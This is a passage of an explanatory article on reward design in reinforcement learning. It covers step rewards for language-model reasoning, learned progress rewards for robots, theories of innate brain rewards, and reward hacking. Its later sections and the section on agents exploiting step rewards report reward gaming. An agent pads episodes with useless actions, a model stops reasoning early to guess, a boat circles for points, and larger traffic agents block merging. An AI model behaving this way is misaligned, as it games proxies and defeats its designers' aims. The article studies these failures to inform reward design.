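The equivalence can fail if no policy always succeeds. In the ten-point problem, a policy that finds the answer half the time and scores zero otherwise averages 5 points, while one that always stops at the ninth point scores 9 without ever solving the problem. Potential-based shaping avoids this by subtracting the partial credit when an attempt fails. Progressive point matching leaves the credit in place, because a model that always fails would otherwise have nothing to learn from.

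Fu and colleagues also proved how much clearer the resulting updates are. Each update comes from a random sample of attempts, and its *signal-to-noise ratio* is the size of the average update divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a task has n points, and the agent reaches each one with probability p once it has reached the points that come before it. With a reward for the final answer alone, the ratio scales as

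p^(n/2)

For p = 0.8 and 40 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. The agent completes the whole task only once in about 7,500 attempts. Averaging over N attempts multiplies the ratio by √N, so the signal becomes as large as the noise only after on the order of 7,500 attempts.

If the whole attempt instead gets one score for the fraction of points it reached, the ratio typically scales as 1/√n, which is about 0.16 for 40 points. This is better, but a point gained in one turn still raises the score of every other turn, including the bad ones. Scoring each turn separately removes that noise. The ratio then stays roughly constant as the task gets longer if each point depends on the one before, and grows as √n if the points are independent. These results leave out constant factors and assume the same p at every point.

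In training runs on sets of arithmetic puzzles and on chains of matrix operations, the advantage of partial-progress rewards over outcome rewards grew exponentially with the number of sub-tasks, as the theorem predicts. Fu and colleagues then tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems of any length. A Gemini model judged which points each attempt had reached. The table shows success rates after 400 million training tokens, by the number of steps between the given facts and the answer.

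| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Correct final answer | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, one score per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Scoring each segment did slightly worse than rewarding the final answer on the shortest problems, but its success rate was five times as high on 16-step problems. The consistency reward did badly at every length, because a step can be logically correct without making progress toward the answer.

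On real competition problems, the results depended on how difficult the training problems were. When the model trained on problems it could sometimes solve, the point reward scored higher than GRPO on the HMMT25 competition (37.9 against 35.4 per cent) but lower on AIME25 (53.5 against 56.0 per cent). When Fu and colleagues trained on problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts, the point reward outperformed every other method, including POPE, which gives the model the beginning of the reference solution to continue from.

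The savings depend on having reference solutions. Larger Gemini models wrote them for the competition problems. In GSM-Infinite, the judge reads the first quarter of an attempt, then the first half, the first three-quarters and the whole, for a total of 2.5 times the attempt's length. The 400 million training tokens do not include the tokens the judge reads.

### A reward that uses 91 per cent of the tokens

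Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, did account for the computation that the reward requires. They compared methods at the same budget of generated tokens, including tokens that the model never trained on, and also at equal training time. The study covers 1,668 runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. Before each part of the study, they wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons.

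Their main experiment tested a sampled step reward. They cut each solution into six segments at five fixed places and had the model write four continuations from each cut. A segment's credit is the change in success rate from its start to its end. If one of the four continuations succeeds from the start and three succeed from the end, the credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The 20 extra continuations per solution used 91 per cent of all generated tokens. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, training with GRPO completed 584 updates and training with the sampled reward completed 50.

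After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the sampled reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with GRPO. At equal tokens it was 14.3 points less accurate, and at equal training time 7.8 points less. The gap in time is smaller because a GPU can write many continuations at once, and the model does not train on them. Singh and colleagues then repeated the test with new random seeds and fewer continuations:

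| Continuations per cut | Difference from GRPO, equal tokens | Difference from GRPO, equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

A learned value function needed much less compute, because it predicts the chance of success from the model's internal activity without generating any text. Its better version finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at equal tokens but 0.7 points behind at equal training time, because fitting the value function made training take 23 to 24 per cent longer.

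Choosing better practice problems raised accuracy more than rewarding partial progress did, and took fewer resources. Before each update, a predictor estimated the model's chance of solving each of 24 problems, and the model trained mostly on those with a chance of about 50 per cent. Such problems produce groups with both right and wrong answers, which GRPO needs. At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, but it brought no significant gain on the other four models with the same pool of problems. Even the two gains were small compared with those from ordinary tuning, and GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them.

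The study has limits that favour GRPO. Solutions were at most 768 tokens long, and most tests of step rewards used shorter ones. Singh and colleagues also adapted published methods to their own training program. The original VinePPO, one of these methods, samples nine continuations at every reasoning step, and its developers reported that it matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

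### When is a step reward worth its price?

The sampled reward allowed one update for every 12 that GRPO could make, so each update had to be about 12 times as useful to match GRPO. By Singh and colleagues' measure of how well an update improves accuracy, each was only 1.56 times as useful.

Setlur and colleagues' analysis explains why the improvement was so small. The continuations came from the model in training, and a model's own progress adds nothing to its average update, so sampling continuations could only reduce the noise. Setlur and colleagues got their five- to sixfold saving from a separate prover, and they used a trained network to predict its progress instead of sampling at every update.

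How much noise a step reward can remove depends on the length of the task and how often the agent already succeeds. In Fu and colleagues' theorem, the number of attempts needed for a clear update with outcome rewards is proportional to 1/pⁿ, where pⁿ is the agent's chance of completing the whole task. As a rough guide that ignores the constants, a step reward that makes each update use 12 times the resources is worthwhile only if the agent solves fewer than one task in 12. In Singh and colleagues' main comparison, the model was already solving 26 per cent of the test problems after 50 updates with the sampled reward, so outcome rewards gave it plenty to learn from.

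On much harder tasks, outcome rewards and sampled continuations both give almost no information. In a 40-step task with p = 0.8, a continuation sampled after the first step succeeds about once in 6,000 attempts. Four continuations will nearly always fail both before and after a step, so the step gets zero credit. Sampling more of the agent's own attempts is therefore inefficient on easy tasks and useless at the start of very hard ones.

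A reference solution or a knowledgeable judge can help on hard tasks because it provides information even when the agent fails. That is why point matching worked on problems the model had never solved, and why Jev's answers helped most when added to plain GRPO, which at first saw mostly failed groups. The benefit must still justify the extra computation. Jev's scores added less than 2 per cent to the training time, so even a small improvement per update would have justified them. The point reward's advantage on 16-step problems is large enough to justify a good deal of reading by a judge, but on 8-step problems scoring each segment gave no advantage, so it would not have justified any extra computation.

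### How agents exploit step rewards

Step rewards give an agent more chances to earn reward without completing the task. Fan and colleagues tested a simple rule in place of Jev: a step earned 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The agent soon stopped taking steps that had no effect, but it increasingly looked around, checked its inventory and examined objects, which satisfied the rule without advancing the chore. Jev gives such steps a score near zero. After 60 rounds, the agent trained with the simple rule succeeded in 11.7 per cent of validation tasks, compared with 32.0 per cent for GRPO alone and 71.1 per cent with Jev's scores.

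An agent can also learn the wrong habit from accurate scores if training compares them with the wrong average. An untrained agent in WebShop usually buys the wrong product, so Jev correctly gives its purchases low scores, while searches score well above average. With a single average for all steps, the agent learns to browse more and buy less, although it can only succeed by buying something. Fan and colleagues therefore compared purchases with other purchases and searches with other searches. The credits for each kind of action then sum to zero, so the agent learns which product to buy from the credits and whether to buy from the outcome reward. They could detect the problem before the first update by checking whether the actions that complete a task scored below average.

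Adding up step rewards makes errors worse. If a reward model mistakenly gives 0.1 to a filler sentence, ten such sentences earn as much as a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes PURE, a method designed to prevent this exploitation by transforming the step rewards and combining them with a check of the final answer. Rewarding only changes in progress also helps, because filler that doesn't change progress then earns no reward.

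Even a reward that points in the right direction can do harm if it is too strong. In separate runs, Singh and colleagues gave the sampled step reward five times the weight of their largest normal setting. The model's accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent during training and ended 12.4 points below GRPO's. Yet the part of the update that only a step reward can provide still matched an independent estimate of the best direction almost perfectly. The model's choices became much more random and moved far from its original behaviour, which suggests it was over-optimising the reward. With weights of 1 or less, accuracy stayed within 3 points of GRPO's, so a lower weight prevented the damage but did not produce a clear gain.

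The length limit on solutions can also create an exploit. When Fu and colleagues trained a model on very hard problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, it learned to guess an answer early and stop reasoning. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model could not solve the problems at all, so all of its reward came from intermediate points and guessing did not help. When both models later had 16,000 tokens, the one trained with the shorter limit did better. Fu and colleagues suggest that a much longer limit would also work, because it would remove the incentive to stop reasoning early.

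Outcome rewards also need careful checks. Singh and colleagues' default checker accepted answers outside the required box, and some models gradually stopped using the box. A strict checker ended this drift without lowering accuracy.

### Learned progress rewards for robots

Running 20 continuations from the middle of a task is slow for a robot, because each one means moving a physical arm. But the robot collects successful and failed attempts as it practises. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) use those attempts to produce a reward for every step.

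Let w⁺ be how often an action in a given state appears in the successful attempts, and w⁻ how often it appears in the failed ones. The reward is

task reward + λ × clip[log(w⁺ / w⁻)]

where λ is a weight and "clip" keeps the logarithm between two fixed limits. With camera images, exact states almost never repeat, so Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to tell whether a step comes from a successful or a failed attempt. If f is its estimated probability of success, f/(1 − f) replaces w⁺/w⁻. A step with f = 0.8 gets log 4, or 1.39, before weighting and clipping, and a step with f = 0.2 gets −1.39. After each new attempt, the program adds it to the record and updates the classifier.

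Tsao and colleagues proved that if actions have predictable results, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the task reward. The proof works because an action that once led to success can do so again. This reasoning fails when results depend on chance, because a reckless move that succeeded once by luck also ends up in the successful set. Real robots are never perfectly predictable, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

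In simulation, Tsao and colleagues trained π₀, a pretrained robot model with 3.3 billion parameters, on four manipulation tasks that it initially completed 10 to 30 per cent of the time. With the learned reward, the model needed about half as many environment steps to reach 90 per cent success as with the task reward alone. On three tasks that involved moving an object from a counter to a cabinet, a smaller policy reached about 90 per cent success with the learned reward but did not improve with any of the other rewards they tested.

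They also trained a real robot arm to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. A person marked each success. The arm's success rate passed 80 per cent on all three tasks, measured over 20 trials at each stage. With the task reward alone, it made no progress on the corn cob or drawer tasks.

Learning slowed when Tsao and colleagues replaced some of the recorded failures with successful attempts, so that the reward penalised failure less. The method needs computation to train a classifier, but no additional attempts, step labels or outside judge. It learns only from attempts the robot has already made, which a person or program marks as successes or failures.

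The robot therefore needs some early successes, which in most of these experiments came from a pretrained policy. For two simulated tasks that had no pretrained policy, Tsao and colleagues supplied 200 successful demonstrations. The learned reward again beat the task reward alone, but it did no better than GAIL, an older method that rewards a robot for resembling demonstrations and never uses the task reward.

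## Do innate reward functions explain why people learn from little data?

Most of Tsao and colleagues' robots got their first successes from a pretrained policy. Children seem to learn with much less help. A 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words, while developers train leading language models on tens of trillions of tokens. In the December 2025 podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Dwarkesh Patel asked a former member of Google DeepMind's neuroscience team how the brain learns from so little data.

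Marblestone had what he called a personal hunch that evolution may have built many specific loss functions, which train different brain areas and switch on at different stages of development. Together they would form a curriculum based on what had helped or harmed earlier generations. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, like mathematically simple loss functions, such as the error in predicting the next token.

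The idea goes back to *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), by Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording. They proposed that the brain optimises cost functions (another name for loss functions), that these functions differ between brain areas and change with age, and that the brain's specialised architecture suits the problems these functions pose. The original proposal therefore included architecture as part of the explanation.

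### Two subsystems

Marblestone relies on Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, for the details. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part has to learn before it is useful. The *learning subsystem* makes up over 90 per cent of the human brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In Byrnes's view, its first outputs are random and all its useful content comes from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains instincts that genes wire directly. It runs reflexes and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. A squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status because their steering subsystems reward different things, though their learning machinery is similar.

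Each subsystem needs its own senses. Mice have an innate circuit that makes them run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird diving at them. The genes cannot connect this reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns from experience and no particular neuron is certain to represent diving birds. The reflex instead uses the superior colliculus, a separate and mostly innate visual system in the midbrain.

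The same difficulty affects rewards. Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed because a scientist he admires has heard him describe that scientist's theory badly on a podcast. Genes cannot contain a rule about scientists or podcasts, and they cannot specify which neurons will represent those concepts.

### How the word "spider" comes to cause a flinch

Byrnes's answer is a predictor that learns to anticipate the steering subsystem's reactions:

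1. Something small and dark moves quickly towards a child's body. An innate detector in the steering subsystem triggers a flinch and a negative reward.
2. A group of neurons in the learning subsystem tries to predict the flinch. These neurons receive a wide range of signals, including the concepts that the cortex has learned so far.
3. The flinch, or its absence, shows what the prediction should have been. Connections from signals that tend to precede flinches grow stronger, and the others weaken.
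4. Later, somebody says, "There's a spider on your back." The concept of a spider activates the predictor, and the steering subsystem reacts although its own detectors have registered nothing.

Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* gives a toy version of step 3, with a predictor that looks 0.3 seconds ahead. Suppose the concept "spider" was active 0.3 seconds before eight of the last ten flinches, but at one in 1,000 other moments. "Kitchen" was active before two of the ten flinches and at a fifth of all other moments. Only the connection from "spider" grows, because "spider" is 800 times as common before a flinch as at other times, while "kitchen" is equally common at both.

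This is supervised learning, which can need much less experience than learning from reward. A negative reward shows only that something went wrong, while the flinch signal also shows what the predictor should have done, much as a wrong press on the two-button door reveals the right button. Byrnes expects evolution to have used supervised learning wherever a correct answer is available in hindsight, but that isn't always the case. For example, a mathematician whose proof fails gets no signal showing what the next line should have been.

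The predictor also changes the reward itself. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes considers someone who sees a large spider and then closes their eyes. If only the innate detector could produce a penalty, it would stop when their eyes closed. The person's value function might treat the hidden spider as bad for a while because it resembles a visible one, but after repeated experience without a penalty, they would learn that hidden spiders are fine. If the predictor's output feeds into the reward, believing that a spider is nearby is enough to produce a penalty, so the person keeps avoiding the spider.

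But the predictor should then unlearn its response to the word "spider" too, since most conversations about spiders end without one appearing. Byrnes's model avoids this by letting the steering subsystem switch to using the prediction as its signal when it has no direct evidence. The prediction and the signal then match, so there is no error to learn from and the connections don't change. The steering subsystem overrides the predictor only in response to its own detectors. A mistaken association could therefore last a long time.

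Marblestone's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, suggests that the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these predictors, which Byrnes calls *Thought Assessors*. One might predict goosebumps, another crying and another laughter. Babies laugh at mild signs of danger in a safe setting, such as tickling. As the predictor learns more abstract signs of harmless danger, jokes can trigger laughter too. Genes have to supply only the basic reaction, some rough cues for it and the means of learning the rest.

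### How much fits in a genome?

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values and so two bits of information, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes in the interview is four times too high.) The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Identifying one target among some 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a complete wiring list would need about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. This is 900,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, most of which has nothing to do with the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) and called the limit a "genomic bottleneck".

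A reward function can be far shorter. Patel suggested that evolution might need only the equivalent of about 1,000 lines of Python to specify one. At 50 characters per line and eight bits per character, that is 50 kilobytes, or 1/15,000 of the genome.

This calculation shows that rich reward functions could fit in the genome, but it gives no reason to prefer them to other compact instructions. As Marblestone pointed out, a program that builds an eight-layer network is hardly longer than one that builds a three-layer network. A learning algorithm is also short. Zador instead concluded from the same bottleneck that the genome stores rules for wiring the brain, and that these rules give animals much of their ability at birth, before they have learned from any reward.

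The 1,000-line estimate also leaves out the detectors. One line can penalise spiders only if another part of the brain can recognise something spider-like. Patel raised this problem, and Marblestone agreed that the steering subsystem would still be complicated. He expected much of the genome's information about the brain to go into wiring that subsystem, but he knew of no estimate of how many base pairs that takes.

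### Evolution as the outer loop

If the hypothesis is right, children can learn from little data because evolution has already drawn on a great deal of data from their ancestors' lives. Evolution is then the outer loop of learning, and each animal's lifetime is one run of the inner loop. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the outer loop as slow and wasteful but tied to what really matters, survival and reproduction. The inner loop is much faster but can optimize for the wrong thing. The essay compares evolution to running a business in which the only feedback is whether the company goes bankrupt, which provides one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions.

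An animal could not learn from reproductive fitness within its own life, because by the time the signal arrived it would be dead or have failed to mate. Evolved rewards, such as those for food, warmth and play, therefore had to arrive sooner. Singh, Lewis and Barto studied this separation of fitness from reward in simulated grids.

Animals inherit useful rewards without repeating the search that produced them, just as anyone can now use DiscoRL's learning rule. But somebody who wants to build the same rewards into a machine has to find them again. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), which considers Marblestone's hypothesis as one of several explanations for human learning speed, argues that a few drives, such as curiosity, may be simple enough to rediscover with little computation. Drives that evolution tuned to one species' way of life would probably take much more.

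### Evidence from animals

Some innate signals do exist. In experiments from around 1991, newborns turned their heads and eyes further to follow a moving face-like pattern than a scrambled one. Byrnes cites work by John Morton and Mark Johnson from that year as evidence that the brainstem directs a baby's attention to faces. A baby who looks at faces gets more practice at recognising people and following what they do.

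*From Simple Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* (2012), by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, turned a similar idea into a computer model. The model starts with a simple detector for events in which one moving thing makes another move. The mover is usually a hand, so these events provide labelled examples of hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the model can learn to tell from a face where the person is looking. The model is one of the closest things to a working version of the hypothesis, although its innate cue supplies labels rather than rewards.

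Imprinting shows how an innate drive can attach to something that an animal's genes could not specify in advance. Goslings have an innate urge to follow, but they learn what to follow from early experience, so a gosling that hatches in front of a person may follow that person around.

Songbirds even compute a reward from something they have learned. Genes can give a young bird the instinct to copy an older bird's song but not the song itself, so the young bird memorises the song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came out closer to the memory or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal, so it performs the song without revising it.

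Brains also seem to have many training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the fly's centre for learned associations. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features instead of one overall reward. They also doubt that a single number could represent an animal's needs. Body temperature and acidity each have lethal limits, and an animal cannot offset exceeding one of them by eating more. A goal such as gathering food while keeping risk below a limit can break two of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues identified for expressing a goal as a reward function. Dulberg and colleagues' agents are closer to how brains seem to work, because they have a separate learner for each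 need.

Marblestone's main anatomical evidence is a 2023 map of cell types in the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues. A disproportionate number of the types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone argues that a learning network can repeat a few cell types many times, whereas innate circuits need distinctive cells that recognise each other and connect without learning. But these regions also control breathing, hormones, temperature and reflexes. The variety of cell types shows that the regions contain a lot of innate structure, but we cannot tell from a count of types how much of it helps train the cortex.

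Most of this evidence is about what animals learn, not how fast they learn it. Researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make an isolated animal seek company, and others that control mating. A mouse with a drive for company will learn about other mice, but finding these circuits doesn't establish whether it learns from fewer encounters than it would with a simple prediction loss.

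Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood came closer to answering this question in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023). They raised newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only object was shown on a screen, and built a virtual copy of the chambers. They trained image-processing networks on what a chick moving through the virtual chamber would see, using a generic loss that encouraged the networks to represent images similarly if they came close together in time. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles.

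A simple loss and a newborn's visual experience were enough to learn this skill. That counts against the idea that animals need elaborate innate objectives to learn from little data. But the result covers only one visual skill, and Marblestone's best examples are social. The chick test also relied on an innate drive, because the experimenters judged recognition by how much time each chick spent near the object it had imprinted on.

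### Other reasons people might learn quickly

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of the gap to unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent almost two decades learning about objects, movement and other people. The article cites a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, in which people played a simple platform game. When the researchers disguised the ladders, enemies and other familiar objects, the time people needed rose from under two minutes to over 20. Prior knowledge saved them a lot of time, but the experiment does not show whether that knowledge came from evolution, innate rewards or ordinary experience.

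A child also receives far more data than words alone, including sights, sounds, touch and movement. By the article's estimate, this stream could match or exceed the training data of a leading language model. Byrnes replied in the comments that people who are born blind or are deafblind are just as intelligent as others, although vision makes up nearly all of the brain's sensory data by volume. The amount of data therefore seems unlikely to be the main explanation, and its quality may matter more. Another commenter pointed out that people can seek out information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a language model in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next.

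Better use of each experience could also explain the gap. EfficientZero V2, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, trained on each Atari game for 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. Its median score was 1.29, where 1 is human performance. It learned from the games' ordinary scores, so this speed did not require a richer reward. Byrnes objects that imagined practice should count as experience when we compare machines with people, because it takes up part of a person's limited lifetime. Someone playing chess in their head isn't observing the world at the same time.

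Marblestone also raised the possibility in the interview that any area of the cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part, such as a sight from a sound or an earlier event from a later one. If so, whatever the brain's reward function is, the cortex could use one experience to make many more kinds of predictions than a language model, which directly learns only to predict the next token.

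The brain's size may contribute too. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same prediction error, and the brain has perhaps 15 times as many synapses as the largest language models are rumoured to have parameters. A better method of adjusting connections seems a less likely explanation. The brain probably does not use backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how much each connection contributed to an error, but biologically realistic alternatives have not outperformed it on large networks.

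Useful innate connections in the learning subsystem could also help explain why people learn from little data, but Byrnes's theory largely rules them out by assuming that this subsystem starts from scratch. A commenter on his post about the predictor questioned this assumption. Newborn opossums, after a gestation of 11 to 13 days, climb to their mother's pouch and find a teat. Byrnes thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus could control this behavior alone, and notes that infant rats still suckle after surgeons remove their cortex. He also argues that a few innate connections in the learning subsystem would not change his broader account, but they would matter for Marblestone's hypothesis because they would give the child a head start that did not come from a reward.

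*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a language model on patterns from simple, randomly chosen grid rules before it saw any text. The model then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation. A short program can therefore give a network useful starting connections without a special reward or real data.

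### How much of the gap is left for rewards?

Curiosity is the strongest example of an innate reward that could help people learn from little data. In Atari games with very sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, ordinary agents rarely reach a reward by chance. Agent57, which received extra reward for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set. Based on this evidence, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* accepts that reward functions are probably part of why people learn from little data.

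Many other drives may have little effect on how fast a person learns. Byrnes separates the innate signals that intelligence plausibly requires, such as curiosity and attention to people and speech, from others, such as compassion, guilt and disgust. People who lack some common social instincts can still understand the world well. Even curiosity may be necessary only at first, because experienced learners know that new information is useful and look for it anyway. Marblestone noted that language models learn language without making eye contact or wanting to imitate anyone.

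Byrnes, whose mechanism Marblestone relies on, apparently does not think rewards are the main reason people learn quickly. In *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he mostly credits an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner plans with a model of the world. His later work on reward functions is mainly about how a reward determines what an agent wants. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says his account of social instincts still needs wiring maps of the brain and other experimental data. Nobody can yet build the complete system he describes, because it requires a learning algorithm that he calls "yet-to-be-invented".

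Marblestone also concedes that the explanations are hard to separate. When Patel suggested that the brain's advantage might come from how it represents information, Marblestone replied that "these questions are all commingled". As long as neuroscientists don't know the brain's learning rule or how its areas connect, any of these explanations could account for fast learning.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

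Simulated infants could separate them. Researchers would give every agent the same body, world, network, learning algorithm and computing budget, and vary only the innate signals:

- a simple prediction loss;
- the same loss plus a reward for novelty;
- the loss, the novelty reward, and a full set of innate detectors with predictors that learn to anticipate them;
- the full set with its signals shuffled, so that they arrive just as often but at the wrong moments.

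After the same amount of experience, all the agents would learn new tasks that none of the signals directly reward, and the researchers would count the attempts each agent needed. If agents with the full set of innate signals learned faster than those with the shuffled signals, the content of the signals would explain the difference. Repeating the test with other networks and learning algorithms would show how much the choice of network and algorithm matters by comparison.

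A better reward might help only because it leads the agent to more useful experiences. The researchers could test this by recording everything an agent with the full set saw and did, then training a new agent on the recording with the simple loss. If the new agent learned later tasks just as quickly, the benefit would come from the data the first agent collected. If it learned more slowly, the innate signals would also have helped the first agent learn more from the same data.

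The result would apply to brains only if the simulated signals resembled real ones. Marblestone wants to map a whole mouse brain, the human steering subsystem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He estimates this would cost hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. Such maps could show how many training signals there are and where they go. To test whether a signal speeds up learning, experimenters would also have to block it in some newborn animals, give them the same sensory input as untreated ones, and compare how much experience each group needs to learn the same skill.

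## How does a reward that speeds learning come to teach the wrong thing?

A reward that speeds up learning, whether it comes from evolution or an engineer, is usually given for something that happens on the way to the goal, so an agent may find a way to collect it without reaching the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

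A simplified race shows how better learning can cause this failure. Suppose the race lasts 100 seconds and a boat that finishes earns 15 points from the targets along the course. A boat that circles in the lagoon earns 20 points if it hits every target as it reappears, but this takes precise steering, so a less skilled agent misses some targets.

| Share of lagoon targets hit | Points for circling | Points for finishing | Policy with the higher reward |
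|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 15 | Finish the race |
| 70% | 14 | 15 | Finish the race |
| 80% | 16 | 15 | Circle |
| 100% | 20 | 15 | Circle |

When the agent's accuracy improves from 70 to 80 per cent, circling starts to earn more reward than finishing the race. The agent switches to circling, so its reward rises from 15 to 16 points while the share of races it finishes falls from 100 per cent to zero. Someone who watches only the score sees steady progress. With a faster learning algorithm, the agent switches sooner.

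DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The reward for the simulated bicycle that rode in circles had the same flaw.

### Which simplified rewards are safe?

The reward an agent trains on is a *proxy* if it stands in for another reward function, the *true reward*, that captures what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as a case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. To work out when this can happen, they compare policies in pairs. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

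J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In the boat race, π is the policy of finishing the race and π′ is the policy of circling.

Their example is a robot that cleans any combination of three rooms and earns a fixed amount for each.

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? | Pair that the proxy ranks wrongly |
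|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

The harmless cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Suppose all three rooms are worth 1 and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. One robot always cleans only the attic. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. Under the proxy, the first robot scores higher, with 1 against an average of 0.9, but its true reward is 1 and the second robot's averages 1.9.

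Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that rarely act at random, doesn't help, because small changes in probabilities can still reverse a ranking. For a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. Potential-based shaping is unhackable even over all policies, since it changes every policy's total by the same amount.

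Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict. A single pair of policies can make a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny or training would never lead from one policy to the other. A policy that solved climate change would score badly on a reward for washing dishes, but a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to discover it. Hackability therefore doesn't guarantee hacking. But the theorem means that a designer who simplifies a reward can't prove it safe for every policy, and has to consider which policies training will reach.

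### Agents that cross a threshold

For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for a person with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and measured the true reward.

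With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these, it fell abruptly because the larger networks had learned a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true reward is higher for shorter journeys, and the proxy is higher when the average speed is higher. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway. If the agent's car merges, all 21 travel at 18 metres per second. If it waits, the other 20 travel at 20 metres per second and the average rises to 400/21, or about 19, even though one car never arrives.

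Training time and precision of control were also measures of capability, alongside network size. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both the proxy and the true reward, but later lowered the true reward. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same.

The traffic failures are the clearest. Whether two of the other cases are failures depends on whose objective counts as the true one. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward includes a political penalty for acting before the public can see signs of infection. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is worse for a patient who mainly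 wants to keep costs down. With some proxies, more capable agents earned a higher true score. In a version of Riverraid that rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, for example, they did so by passing more checkpoints.

Pan and colleagues also found that hacking occurred even when the proxy reward rose and fell with the true reward, as it did for most of the proxies across 30 attempts per policy. This correlation was lower for fully trained policies than for policies from the first 1 per cent of training, so a designer who tests a proxy on early behaviour will overestimate how well it tracks the true reward after training.

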